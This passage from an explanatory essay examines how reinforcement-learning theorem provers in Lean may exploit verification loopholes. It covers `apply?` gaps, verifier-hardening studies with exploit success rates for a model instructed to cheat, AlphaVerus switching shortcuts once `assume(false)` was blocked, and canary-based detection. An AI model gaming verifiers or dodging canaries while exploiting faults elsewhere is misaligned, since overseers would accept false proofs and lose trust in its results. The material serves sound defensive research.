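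Ammanamanchi and colleagues, like GasStationManager, expect exploitation, writing that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole" that raises their reward. This is too strong in general. DeepSeek's 671B model did not develop the `apply?` habit, and training can only reward a loophole that the prover finds at least once. At DeepSeek's 8,192 proofs per iteration, a prover would make about 8.2 million attempts in 1,000 iterations. A loophole found once in a million attempts would turn up about eight times, while one found once in a billion would have less than a 1% chance of turning up at all.

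These odds change when the model can look for loopholes deliberately. An agent can read Lean's public source code, run experiments and build on what it learns. In the summer of 2026, people found kernel bugs this way using models much stronger than the provers of May 2025. Rute's exception has partly come true, although no known prover has used a kernel bug to gain reward.

Two studies of other kinds of tasks measured how well repeated repair prevents exploits. In both, one model attacked a task's verifier, another patched the weakness, and a check confirmed that honest solutions still passed. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the success rate of previously known exploits fell from 62% to 0% on KernelBench, where models write fast programs for graphics processors. On Terminal Bench, a collection of command-line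 tasks, the rate fell only from 50% to 39%. Much of the difference is probably because the KernelBench tasks share one verifier, so a single repair protects all of them, while most Terminal Bench tasks need their own tests.

In the later study, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, used a weaker model for up to 15 rounds of repair on 102 Terminal Bench tasks. They then told Claude Opus 5 to cheat. Its success rates were:

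| State of the verifier | Opus 5 cannot read the verifier | Opus 5 can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Moved to a separate sandbox | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| After 2 rounds | 18.3% | 76.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 72.9% |
| After 10 rounds | 12.7% | 67.0% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% |

Every round helped, but most of the improvement came in the first few, and the rates in both columns stayed well above zero. On KernelBench, the success rate without access to the verifier reached 0% for two of the three attacking models, but with access, all three still succeeded in 44% to 81% of attempts. These models were asked to cheat, so the rates are much higher than those to expect from a prover trying to prove theorems.

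Lean has an advantage over both benchmarks because its logic defines exactly what counts as a proof. A Terminal Bench test can only check for some signs that an agent did the work. Comparator can check the whole proof of a fixed statement, and a repair to Comparator covers every theorem. Rute's view therefore seems mostly right for hidden gaps, added axioms and changed statements. Specifications are more like Terminal Bench's tests, since somebody has to get each one right separately and fixing one does little for the others.

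VeruSAGE's cheat checker reduced cheating to below 1.5% of tasks but did not eliminate it. In AlphaVerus, the model switched to other shortcuts after the researchers blocked `assume(false)`.

A fix also helps only if the harness uses a version of Lean that includes it and later changes don't undo it. The tree-search experiments, published in August 2026, still used Lean 4.15, although Lean's developers had fixed the `apply?` fault in 4.20. The experiments' harness also searched only the source text for `sorry`, so it missed the gaps that a failed `apply?` left. Lean 4.19 introduced a fault in `#print axioms`.

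Even steady repairs may not lower the share of accepted proofs that are false, because that share depends on the ratio of e to h. In the earlier case, e was 0.001 and h was 0.0001, and 91% of accepted proofs were false. A repair that cuts e to 0.0001 lowers this to 50%. If the developers then move on to problems that are ten times harder for the prover, with h = 0.00001, the share returns to 91%. A better prover lowers the share, since it raises h on the same problems.

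GasStationManager proposed assuming that the checker has bugs and designing training to expose them. One idea was to have a language model read accepted proofs without access to Lean. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 both noticed that `apply?` left a gap in DeepSeek's false miniF2F proof, but they also rejected a valid proof whose tactics they could not follow. Ulusan and colleagues later tested models on pairs of correct and incorrect Lean proofs. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, gave the correct proof the higher score in 70% of pairs, while DeepSeek's 7B prover did so in 14%. Newer models are probably better, but scores this unreliable would suit choosing which proofs to inspect, not setting rewards.

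His other idea was to mix canaries, which are statements the developers know to be false, into the training problems. No valid proof of a canary exists, so any accepted proof exposes a fault. This provides the outside evidence of correctness that Moya and colleagues show a developer needs. With e = 0.001, 32 attempts at each of 100 canaries would have about a 96% chance of revealing at least one false acceptance. The real chance could be much lower because, as Rute pointed out, a language model might not seriously try to prove a blatantly false statement, so the canaries would have to look like plausible theorems.

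GasStationManager also worried that developers who discard a model caught by a canary and keep one that passed may be selecting for provers that avoid the canaries but still exploit the fault elsewhere. It would be safer to use the false proof to find and repair the fault, then recheck the earlier accepted proofs and resume training from a version of the model that had not yet learned from any false proofs.
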